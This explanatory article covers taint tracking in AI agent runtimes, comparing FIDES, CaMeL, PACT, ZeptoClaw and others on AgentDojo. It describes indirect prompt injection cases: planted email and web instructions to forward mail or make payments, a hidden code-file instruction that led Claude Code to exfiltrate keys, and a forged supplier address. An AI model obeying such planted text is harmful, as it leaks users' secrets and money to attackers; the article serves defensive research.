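# Taint tracking in agent runtimes and the data flows it misses in unmonitored subprocesses

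## What do taint tracking and an agent runtime do?

Taint tracking is a computer security technique that marks data from a risky source and carries the mark along as a program copies, combines and changes the data. The program can then refuse a dangerous operation that would use marked data. An agent runtime, also called a harness, is the software around a language model that keeps the conversation, carries out the operations the model requests and returns the results. Researchers have begun to add taint tracking to agent runtimes because agents read web pages and emails from strangers and then act with their users' files, accounts and money.

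### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a runtime turns that text into action. The runtime sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The runtime repeats this until the model replies to the user.

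Most of the tools are ordinary. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a coding runtime with tools to read, write, edit, list and search files, fetch a web page, and run a shell command, which is a line of text that starts one or more programs.

The model can access files and the network only through the runtime, which can inspect a tool call before executing it and can refuse. The runtime has less control over what it returns to the model. It keeps messages separate by role (system, user, assistant, tool), but joins them into one string before the model processes them.

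### Indirect prompt injection

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model processes trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens, with no separation between instructions and data at the source. This is the root of the security problem because it lets a sentence in a fetched web page steer the model much as a sentence from the user can.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the name indirect prompt injection for attacks that exploit this. The attacker plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it, without ever talking to the model, and the text then acts as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues showed the attack working against Bing's GPT-4 chat, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails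 about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

Prompt injections now appear on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and Forcepoint found a page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, aimed at any agent able to make payments. Many of the injections were harmless, including pranks that ask an agent to tweet like a bird, and neither company found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Susceptibility also varies by model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 4 of the 26 models tested by the security company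 Zscaler made a fraudulent payment.

Four of the 26 models fell for the attack, and the other 22 might still fall for pages that Zscaler didn't try. Training a model to ignore injected instructions makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule one out. With taint tracking, the runtime checks where the data behind an action came from, and the result doesn't depend on whether the attack fooled the model.

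### Sources, sinks and propagation rules

The vocabulary of taint tracking comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) divides a taint policy into three parts: how taint enters a program, how it spreads and where the program checks for it.

A **source** is a place where untrusted or secret data enters, such as an agent's web fetch. The tracker attaches a **taint label** to the data there, which records where the data came from or how far it is trusted. A **propagation rule** determines the label of each operation's output from the labels of its inputs. Labels are checked at a **sink**, an operation where tainted data could do harm, such as sending an email or making a payment.

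Schwartz and colleagues work through a three-line program. The first line reads a number from outside and doubles it to get x, the second adds 5 to x to get y, and the third jumps to the instruction at address y. With an input of 20, x is 40 and y is 45. The input is tainted, so x is tainted too, and y is tainted because the propagation rule for addition taints a result if either operand is tainted. The jump is the sink, because an attacker who picks the address controls what the program does next. The tracker halts the program there because y is tainted, without checking whether 45 is a harmful address.

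A taint label tracks what influenced a piece of data. It doesn't show whether a statement is true or a request is reasonable, though it is easy to misread that way when the data is meaningful text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of how agent runs are recorded, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it. It notes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

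### Denning's lattice

When data is marked only as tainted or untainted, the only rule needed is that a result is tainted if either input is. Real policies have more kinds of label, so it is less obvious how to label a result that combines inputs with different labels. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the general answer, which today's agent systems still use.

Denning assigns every file, variable or other container a security class. A flow relation states which classes may flow into which. A combining operator gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. Current papers write the relation as ⊑ and the operator as ⊔, and call the operator the **join**. Denning argued that the meaning of information flow forces the join to satisfy two conditions:

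- A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B. Each input may flow into the class of the result.
- If A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C. Any container that may receive both inputs separately may also receive their combination.

The join is thus the lowest class that covers all the inputs, so it is only as restrictive as safety requires. Classes ordered this way, with a top and a bottom, form a lattice.

For trust, the smallest useful lattice has two levels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. It may look odd to put "trusted" at the bottom. The order runs from the least restricted data to the most restricted: trusted data may go anywhere, including places that accept untrusted data, while untrusted data must stay out of places that demand trusted data. The joins follow:

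T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted.

Because the model's flow relation is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation in it is secure. This makes the model practical, since a tracker needs only a local rule for each operation and never has to analyse the program as a whole. However, the tracker has to observe every operation, and Denning named detecting and monitoring all the operations that cause flows as the main difficulty in guaranteeing security.

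### Integrity and confidentiality

The labels T and U are **integrity** labels, which record how far data can be trusted so that bad data can be kept from influencing important actions. **Confidentiality** labels record how secret data is and are used to keep secrets from people who should not have them. *SPA* (2026) traces these ideas to two classic computer security models, Biba for integrity and Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality.

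Confidentiality and integrity labels obey the same lattice rules, but a piece of data can be restricted by one and not the other. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a search of a company database returns trusted, confidential data, whereas a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. Their system therefore gives each piece of data both labels. It can also use sets of people in place of the two levels. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both, so the join of confidentiality labels is the intersection of the readers. If the same groups are instead the possible *writers*, any of the four could have shaped the combined text, so the join of integrity labels is the union.

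*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a real attack on the coding agent Claude Code that involved both kinds of failure. Untrusted text steered the agent when an instruction hidden in a code file led it to read secret keys. Secret data then reached an outsider when the agent sent the keys out through a network command it could run without human approval. A confidentiality check alone would have stopped the keys from leaving, but the hidden instruction would still have steered the agent.

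Labels sometimes have to be removed. **Declassification** is the deliberate, authorised removal of a secrecy label, as when a company publishes its accounts. **Endorsement** is the same for an untrusted label, as when a user confirms that an address from a web page is right.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning also distinguished two ways in which information moves. An **explicit flow** happens when an operation transfers data, or something computed from it, into a new place. An **implicit flow** happens when data decides what gets done. Denning's example is the statement

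if a = 0 then b := c

If a program copies c into b only when a is 0, the copy is an explicit flow from c to b. There is also an implicit flow from a to b, even when a is not 0 and the program copies nothing, because anyone who knows b's earlier value can learn something about a by seeing that b hasn't changed. A tracker that follows only copies will miss this implicit flow.

Implicit flows are common in agents. Suppose a user's address book holds a sales contact and a complaints contact, and text on a web page leads the agent to email the complaints contact. The address came from the trusted address book, so a check on the address alone would pass, even though the page determined who got the email. Costa and colleagues prove that their basic form of label tracking controls explicit flows of secret data, but accept that an observer may still infer a limited amount from which tools the agent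 calls. They argue that preventing this leak too would essentially require the runtime to forbid every publicly visible action after any step that might have read a secret. That would rule out a lot of useful work, so accepting the limited leak seems reasonable.

Trackers can therefore make two kinds of error. **Under-tainting** is failing to label data that the source influenced, and **over-tainting** is labeling data that it did not influence. In attack detection, according to Schwartz and colleagues, under-tainting means a missed attack and over-tainting means a false alarm. There is a trade-off between the two errors. A tracker that labels everything never misses a flow, but it is useless because every action looks suspect.

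### An example in five steps

Suppose that a user asks an agent to collect price and contact details from a supplier's website, put them into a table and email an enquiry to the sales department. The agent goes about it like this:

1. It fetches the supplier's web page.
2. It writes the text of the page to a file, notes.txt.
3. It runs a converter program, which reads notes.txt and writes table.csv.
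4. It reads table.csv.
5. It sends an email to an address that it found in the table.

The web fetch in step 1 is the source and the email in step 5 is the sink. Under the policy "no untrusted recipient address", the runtime may execute send_email(to, body) only if *to* is labeled T. The body may be untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest the same split for messages, since it is normal for a message to quote a web page but not for a web page to pick the recipient.

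Anyone who can edit the supplier's page can put their own address on it and receive the enquiry, along with whatever the user attached. This attack needs no injected instruction, because the agent does what the user asked but uses the attacker's address. Even a model that ignored every instruction in web pages would send the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about defences that rely on separating instructions from data.

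Under this policy, the runtime must also stop a legitimate email until the user endorses the address, because the supplier's real address comes from the same page as a forged one would. One confirmation is a small inconvenience for an email that might carry an order.

The flow in this example is also explicit, because each step copies the address from one place to another. Taint tracking handles explicit flows best.

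### Subprocesses

Fetching a page, writing a file and sending an email can all be functions inside the runtime, but the converter in step 3 is a separate program that the runtime has to start through the operating system. A program that the runtime or one of its tools starts this way is a **subprocess**.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the life of a process into a few basic operations. A *fork* duplicates a running process, creating a parent and a child. An *exec* replaces the child's program with a different one. The child then reads and writes files and exits. In step 3, the runtime forks, the child runs the converter, and the converter reads notes.txt, writes table.csv and exits. The runtime has the command it issued and whatever the converter printed, but it does not observe the reads and writes, so the address can lose its label. A subprocess may also start its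 own subprocesses, and some keep running after their parent exits. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single tool call can run arbitrary scripts and touch many files.

Coding agents do this often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. The agents made about 2 million tool calls, and more than 45% of these were shell commands, mostly for handling files and for git, which records versions of code. The developers all opted in to logging, so they may not be typical, but the share is too large to be explained by the sample alone.

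The shell's share is even larger when measured by time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on software repair tasks with two models. Shell commands took 80.6% of all tool time with one model and 98.8% with the other. Running the project's tests took the largest part of that time, and package installation took about a tenth. With the second model, short Python programs accounted for 27%. Most of this is unavoidable, because an agent has to run the code to find out whether a repair works, and running code means starting a program.

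Giving an agent little besides the shell can also save money. Fan and colleagues compared this kind of interface with a full set of file, search and web tools. Models that were weak at writing shell commands did better with the full set, but those that were good at it managed with the shell alone at substantially lower cost, because they could combine several operations in one call.

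## How does an agent runtime attach and carry labels?

Agent runtimes differ mainly in what they attach a label to. Some keep one label for the whole conversation, some label each piece of data separately, and some record a history for each argument of a tool call. At least one propagates no labels and searches the arguments at the sink for text that came from outside.

The differences appear even when the runtime observes everything. Suppose the agent in the supplier example skips the converter (step 3) and reads notes.txt back with the runtime's own file tool before it sends the email. There is no subprocess, so any missing label is due to the design itself.

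### One label for the whole conversation

A **context label** is a single label for everything the model has read so far. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from this design and call it the basic planner. A planner is the part of the runtime that decides what to do after each message. This one remembers the conversation history and the context label, written c here. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the planner does the following:

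1. It adds the message to the history.
2. It replaces c with c ⊔ ℓ.
3. If the message came from the user or a tool, it sends the history to the model, with c as the label of the whole.
4. If the message is a tool call from the model, it requests the call and gives the call and every argument the label ℓ.
5. If the message is a final reply, it passes the reply to the user with the label ℓ.

A join never moves down the lattice, so c can rise but never fall.

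The loop around the planner supplies the other labels. It gives a model's answer the join of the labels on everything the model received. This is a cautious default, because the runtime can't see which parts of its input the model used. (Less cautious rules exist, which try to work out what the model relied on.) Before a tool runs, the loop checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, the tool runs and its result gets this label:

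label of the call ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of everything the tool may read

The loop puts the same label on everything the tool may write. Costa and colleagues write R(f) for the stored items that a tool f may read and W(f) for those it may write, and somebody has to specify both sets correctly for every tool. This is easy for a file tool because the file's path is one of the tool's arguments. The new label replaces the old one, which is correct when a tool overwrites a file. But if a tool appends to a file, R(f) must include that file, or the old contents lose their label.

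In the supplier example, the conversation starts with the label T. The page is U, so the fetch result is U and the context label rises to U. From then on, every model answer and every argument in its tool calls is U. The write labels notes.txt U, the read returns U data, and the runtime refuses to send the email because the recipient is labeled U.

The refusal is correct, but the runtime would also refuse if the user had typed the address into the original request. The model generates the tool call from a context that contains the page, so every argument inherits the page's label. After the agent reads one web page, it can't send anything for the rest of the conversation without approval.

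The label on notes.txt makes no difference here, because the context is already U when the agent reads the file. It would matter in a later conversation that starts at T, where it would be the only remaining sign that the text came from a stranger.

### Hiding untrusted results in variables

FIDES, the full system of Costa and colleagues, keeps untrusted text out of the model's context. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the label of each part with the context label. If showing a part would raise the context label, the planner stores that part in its own memory, with its label, and gives the model only a variable name. The model still sees the rest. In a list of emails, it might see the dates, but only a variable name in place of each subject and body.

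The model can use the names of stored values as tool arguments. Just before the tool runs, the planner replaces each name with the value and its label. A single call can therefore combine a trusted decision with an untrusted argument, which isn't possible with the basic planner.

FIDES also provides a **quarantined model**, a second language model that has no tools. The planner's model can query it about a variable, and FIDES stores the output in a new variable. The output's label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables used. In the example, the agent uses the quarantined model to extract the sales address from the notes.

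| Step | Context label, basic planner | Context label, FIDES | Label of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the page | U | T | page text: U |
| 2. Write notes.txt | U | T | notes.txt: U |
| 4. Read notes.txt | U | T | text read back: U |
| 5. Send the email | U | T | address found in the notes: U |

Both designs stop the email if the policy requires a trusted recipient. They differ when the user supplies the address. FIDES then sends the email, even if the body contains text from the page, because the recipient is labeled T and the policy allows an untrusted body.

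Hiding makes FIDES depend more heavily than the basic planner on correct file labels, which matters a good deal for subprocesses. With the basic planner, a lost file label does no harm within the same conversation because the context is already U. With FIDES, the context is still T at step 4, so protection depends entirely on the label of notes.txt. If that label were missing, the planner would treat the text as trusted, show it to the model and leave the context at T.

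Some tasks can't proceed without information from the hidden text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The model can open the variable and read the emails, which raises the context label, or it can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. FIDES records the answer's type next to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text, because an attacker can still make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it.

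The model in FIDES doesn't know the policies, so it sometimes opens a variable needlessly and blocks its own next step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, PRUDENTIA, that gives the model information about labels and policies. It can also prompt the user to endorse a text before opening it. If a harmless email lists ten tasks that each need a trusted context, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With no human approval allowed, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark described below.

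### Tracking each value in an interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, makes the model commit to a plan before it has read any outside data. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program. For the supplier example, the plan might look like this:

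```
page = fetch(supplier_url)
write_file("notes.txt", page)
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the sales address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=enquiry)
```

The privileged model never receives the contents of *page*, *notes* or *address*. A quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted text, as in FIDES.

This division of labour comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. Planted text can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the forged-address attack from the supplier example still works.

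CaMeL uses labels to fix this weakness. For each value, the interpreter tracks every value it was computed from and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record the data's source and who may read it. At each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and everything they depend on against that tool's policy. For send_email, Willison gives the same rule as in the supplier example: the recipient must be trusted, or the user must approve.

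Dependency tracking alone can't label *notes* in the supplier plan. *notes* comes from a call to read_file whose only argument is a fixed file name, so nothing in the program connects it to *page*. The file tool has to supply the label. It could keep a label for each file, as FIDES does, or treat the contents of every file as untrusted.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection of the plan as control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an "if" statement the program takes, but it can't add a branch.

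The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what its tools return. It can't carry out "do whatever is on my to-do list", because it would have to read the list to know which tools to call. Its program must also parse results whose format the model has never seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool in their tests. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, cite a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. FIDES is more flexible because its model can read a variable's contents and change its plan, though it can then take fewer actions.

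Labels can also be lost when one CaMeL agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running GPT-5.2: one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database didn't affect the first two agents, whose privileged models never saw it. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

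Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label disappeared because the connection between the agents carried only text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making the connection carry an instruction, which may not depend on any tool output, and a separate set of variables that keep their labels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repaired connection.

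A compiler can also prove some of a program's flows safe before the program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes code in Scala, and secret data arrives in a wrapper. The compiler lets code compute with the contents only through functions that can't write files or use the network. This prevents leaks of the secret data and needs no tracking at run time, but untrusted text can still influence what the agent decides to do within its permissions.

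### A history for each argument

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that lets the agent replan after every result and focuses on the arguments of each tool call. PACT extends the distinction between an email's recipient and its body to the arguments of every tool.

Every value in PACT carries three things: the set of sources that contributed to it, a trust level, and a list of obligations, which are requirements the value has yet to meet. The trust levels are

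TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

When two values combine, PACT keeps the sources and obligations of both and takes the lower of their trust levels. A sentence made from the user's words and a web page therefore has the sources {user, web_fetch} and the trust level EXTERNAL. PACT takes the minimum where FIDES takes the join because PACT puts trusted data at the top, the reverse of the T ⊑ U order.

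In PACT, each tool has a contract that assigns every argument a role. For example, a recipient or file path is a *target*, a shell command is a *command*, and the text of a message is *content*. The contract also sets a minimum trust level and a list of forbidden sources for each argument. PACT runs the tool only if every argument has enough trust, no forbidden source and no outstanding obligation. A contract can name a trusted procedure that waives one failed check for one role, a narrow form of endorsement. The value still keeps its full list of sources.

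The list of sources matters most when data passes through several tools. Suppose an agent fetches a web page, has a tool summarise it and puts the summary into a server's configuration file. PACT gives a tool's result the trust level declared for that tool, which may be TOOL_OUTPUT for an internal summariser. A monitor that checks only the latest step treats the summary as internal tool output and allows it, even though the web page's author may have determined every word.

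PACT still lists web_fetch as a source of the text. If the contract forbids that source for the configuration, PACT blocks the call, however many tools the text went through. In a controlled test, Fan, Li and colleagues switched off the memory of earlier steps, and security fell from 100% to 80%, while the agent completed just as many legitimate tasks. Switching off the roles instead left security at 100% but cut task completion from 100% to 40%.

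These tests supplied PACT with the true source of every value. A real runtime has to infer the source, because the model writes each argument as new text with no record of where it came from. PACT first looks for an exact match with something the user wrote, then with part of an earlier tool result, and then for a simple transformation of a known value. If the source is still unclear, PACT assumes low trust for sensitive arguments, such as a recipient, and uses a language model to guess the source of others. On 20 real tools, this procedure found the right source 77.4% of the time, and a similar procedure for drafting contracts chose the right role 87.1% of the time. PACT's perfect scores with known sources are therefore weak evidence of how safe a deployed version would be.

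Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry gets its histories from the agent, which must report each argument's sources and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. An agent under an attacker's influence could misreport this, so Agent-Sentry also compares each action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs, checks sensitive values against a list, and leaves the remaining doubtful cases to a language model. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections, which is useful but isn't the kind of guarantee that FIDES and CaMeL aim for.

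In the supplier example, PACT would stop the email even without a label on notes.txt. The recipient is a target, which needs a trust level of at least USER, and by default PACT gives anything read from a file the level EXTERNAL. The same default would wrongly block an address from a contact list that the user had typed and saved.

### Matching text at the sink

ZeptoClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses a much simpler mechanism, also called taint tracking in its source code (version 0.9.1). The mechanism has sources, labels and sinks but no propagation rule. When a tool returns outside data, ZeptoClaw stores a piece of the text. When the agent later calls a sensitive tool, ZeptoClaw searches the arguments for that piece.

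ZeptoClaw labels a tool's results according to the tool's name. Results from the built-in web tools, and from plugins the user hasn't listed as trusted, get the label ExternalNetwork, and ZeptoClaw keeps the first 200 bytes of their text. It also scans the full output of every tool for the typical beginnings of passwords and access keys, and stores a short marker, labeled Secret, for each one it finds. The shell rejects text with either label, while the web tools and the messaging tool reject only secrets.

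This works when data arrives at the sink as an exact copy. If a web page consists of a short shell command and the agent tries to run that command, ZeptoClaw blocks it. It also recognises an access key from deep inside a long document, because it scans the whole text for secrets.

ZeptoClaw detects tainted data only when the entire stored piece reappears. It therefore misses a single address taken from a page, a summary, a translation, or a command that the model wrote after reading instructions on the page. It can also raise false alarms. If a plugin returns one common word, ZeptoClaw treats any later shell command containing that word as tainted.

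Unlike the other designs, text matching doesn't depend on an unbroken chain of labels, because it checks the text itself. ZeptoClaw gives no network label to the result of reading a file, but a verbatim copy of a stored piece would still match after passing through notes.txt or a program that the runtime never observed. This advantage is lost once a program along the way changes the text.

ZeptoClaw would let the supplier email go out because its messaging tool doesn't block outside data. Even if it did, the address alone wouldn't match the stored beginning of the page. The mechanism is a reasonable, low-overhead way to catch downloaded commands and leaked keys, which are its intended targets. But "taint tracking" in a product description can evidently mean something far weaker than what Denning had in mind.

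### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems use the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It includes 97 ordinary user tasks and a set of injections planted in the data the agent reads.

In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES when policy checks were off. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded a few successes, but on inspection these were calls the runtime had refused, actions the policy allowed, or changes to the wording of a reply.

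Two choices in the experimental setup limit this result. Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks. Their policy for consequential actions also checked only the label of the call, not those of its arguments. Under that policy, FIDES would send the supplier email to a forged address, because the model's context is still clean when it decides to send the email. FIDES can check the recipient separately, but the benchmark figures don't measure that check.

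The same choice affects the case for PACT. FIDES and CaMeL both carry a label for each argument, and both papers' policies can single out the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues argue that the two systems judge a tool call as a whole and so can't treat a recipient differently from a body. Their criticism fits the FIDES benchmark policy but not the design of either system.

The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack. The GPT-4o and o1 figures are averages over the four environments, calculated from Costa and colleagues' results. The others come from Fan, Li and colleagues, who ran CaMeL themselves.

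| Model | No defence | Context label with checks | FIDES with checks | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | – | – |
| o1 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 | – | – |
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | – | – | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | – | – | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | – | – | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | – | – | 28.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | – | – | 30.9 | 46.4 |

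Hiding data in variables clearly helps, and helps more with a better model. FIDES beat the plain context label by 8 points with GPT-4o and by 16 with o1, which used the variables better. The travel environment was an exception with both models. Many of its tools are safe to use in an untrusted context, so the plain context label did little harm there, while handling variables gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

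PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL with every model, but the evidence on security is much weaker. Fan, Li and colleagues report 100% security for both systems, but they used only 27 injection tasks, and their undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them. With Qwen-max, the undefended agent failed against only one attack. For PACT with Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives 100% in a table but 96.3% in the text, a difference of one attack.

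They also tested FIDES, which failed to stop between one and four of the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues saw similar behaviour only when the policy checks were off, so the two teams probably configured FIDES differently.

*SecureClaw* (2026) independently tested CaMeL's released code, with an adapter, on 629 combinations of a task and an attack. None of the attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

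Some of the lost tasks are an artefact of the scoring. Kolluri and colleagues point out that these tests treat a refused call as final, whereas a real runtime would prompt the user for approval. The undefended agent is scored as if the user had approved every call. A fairer measure is how often each system interrupts the user. Even simple label tracking reduced interruptions by up to a third, with no loss in completed tasks.

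The models in the table are also old, and stronger ones lose less performance under the restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On their version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. They warn that attackers who adapt to a model still succeed against every frontier model, so the benchmark's attacks are probably outdated.

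## What happens to a label when text passes through the language model?

An **uninstrumented transformation** is a step that changes or moves data without the tracker observing how, so the tracker has no exact rule for propagating labels. The language model is one, so every agent contains at least one. If the agent in the supplier example writes "We would like a quote for 40 units", the runtime does not record which words came from the user and which from the supplier's page. The model may also have translated, shortened or merged its sources.

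The runtime assembles the model's input, so it knows everything that went in and can always label the output with the join of all the input labels, as FIDES does by default. Costa and colleagues describe this rule as sound, meaning that it never misses a flow, but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes label propagation through models as an open problem and the join as the only safe option for now. Several groups have nevertheless tried to improve on it.

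Propagating labels more selectively than the join, which gives the output every input's label, has some benefit in a single call, but less than one might expect. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in 2,103 families of open-source projects, where programs usually insert data into a prompt template. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted values didn't reach the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. The join was therefore correct for most inputs. The problem is worse in agents because needless labels accumulate and, according to *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), end up tainting nearly all later context.

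### Regenerating the answer from fewer messages

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller set of messages that would have produced much the same answer. Their procedure is called permissive propagation:

1. Run the model on the full context to get an answer.
2. Pick a more permissive label L′, and keep only the messages with labels at or below L′.
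3. Measure how likely the model finds the same answer given only those messages. If the likelihood has barely dropped, accept L′ and try a still more permissive label.
4. Run the model again on the remaining messages, and return the new answer with the label L′.

The measure in step 3 is perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

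Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. The procedure accepts L′ if removing the other messages raises the perplexity by at most a tolerance λ.

Suppose the user typed the sales address and asked for a short enquiry, and the context contains the untrusted page. The first draft might have a perplexity of 1.10 with the page and 1.25 without it. With λ = 0.2, the value in Siddiqui and colleagues' agent experiment, the runtime discards the draft, writes a new one from the user's message alone and labels it T. An email that has to quote the supplier's prices is much less likely without the page, so its label stays U.

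Step 4 makes this safe because it draws the returned answer only from messages at or below L′. Planted text could mislead the heuristic search in steps 2 and 3, but a bad choice would produce a worse answer, not a false label. A small leak remains, because untrusted text can affect which label the search picks and therefore which answer the user gets.

The guarantee assumes that every input label is correct. For documents with no label, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest the most restrictive one.

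The search tests one set of messages for each possible label, so two trust levels need only one test. The number of tests can grow exponentially if every document has its own label. To shorten the search, the procedure assumes that extra documents never make the model worse at predicting the answer. In practice they sometimes do, so the search can overlook the best label. An attacker can exploit this by adding distracting material that keeps the label at U, which blocks useful work but doesn't let anything through.

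Siddiqui and colleagues tested the procedure on Llama-2, which is now an old model. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, and the search found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2% of questions with the smaller version and 13% with the larger.

Real text was harder. On questions about news articles, the smaller model found a better label in 57% of the cases where one existed, and 23% of its improved labels left out a label that belonged there. In conversations with tools, it improved 17 of the 20 labels that could be improved, and the larger model improved 19. The paper's headline figure of 85% comes from those 20 conversations.

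### Screening the history before the model answers

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the runtime decides what the model may use before the model writes its final message. It divides the history into labeled regions, and a screener predicts which regions the next step needs. The runtime then joins the labels of those regions and masks every region whose label is not at or below the joined label. The model writes its final message from the remaining regions. If its next tool call breaks the policy for the joined label, the runtime asks the user.

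Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and identifies the relevant regions. The other has the main model write a throwaway draft from the full history. It then runs a small open model over the history and the draft and records its attention, the weights that determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. A small neural network, trained on 40 labeled test cases, uses these weights to decide whether each region is relevant. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

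Security here depends on masking rather than on the screener's 81% accuracy, which would be too low for that purpose. The final message can't draw on a region that the runtime has masked, so masking plays the same role as regeneration does in permissive propagation. If the screener names too many regions, the user gets needless questions, and if it names too few, the model lacks information for the task.

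On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One injection was in text labeled trusted, so RTBAS didn't track it. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Completion rates on the Slack tasks were far lower, at 22% and 33%, because many of those tasks involve acting on content from an untrusted website. The tests again treated a refused call as final.

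Screening roughly doubled the average time for a banking task, from 4.4 seconds undefended to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the language model. Zhong and colleagues argue that permissive propagation is much slower still, needing 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. That is a worst case, but if the levels form a single chain, the search stops at the first one that fails, after a handful of calls at most.

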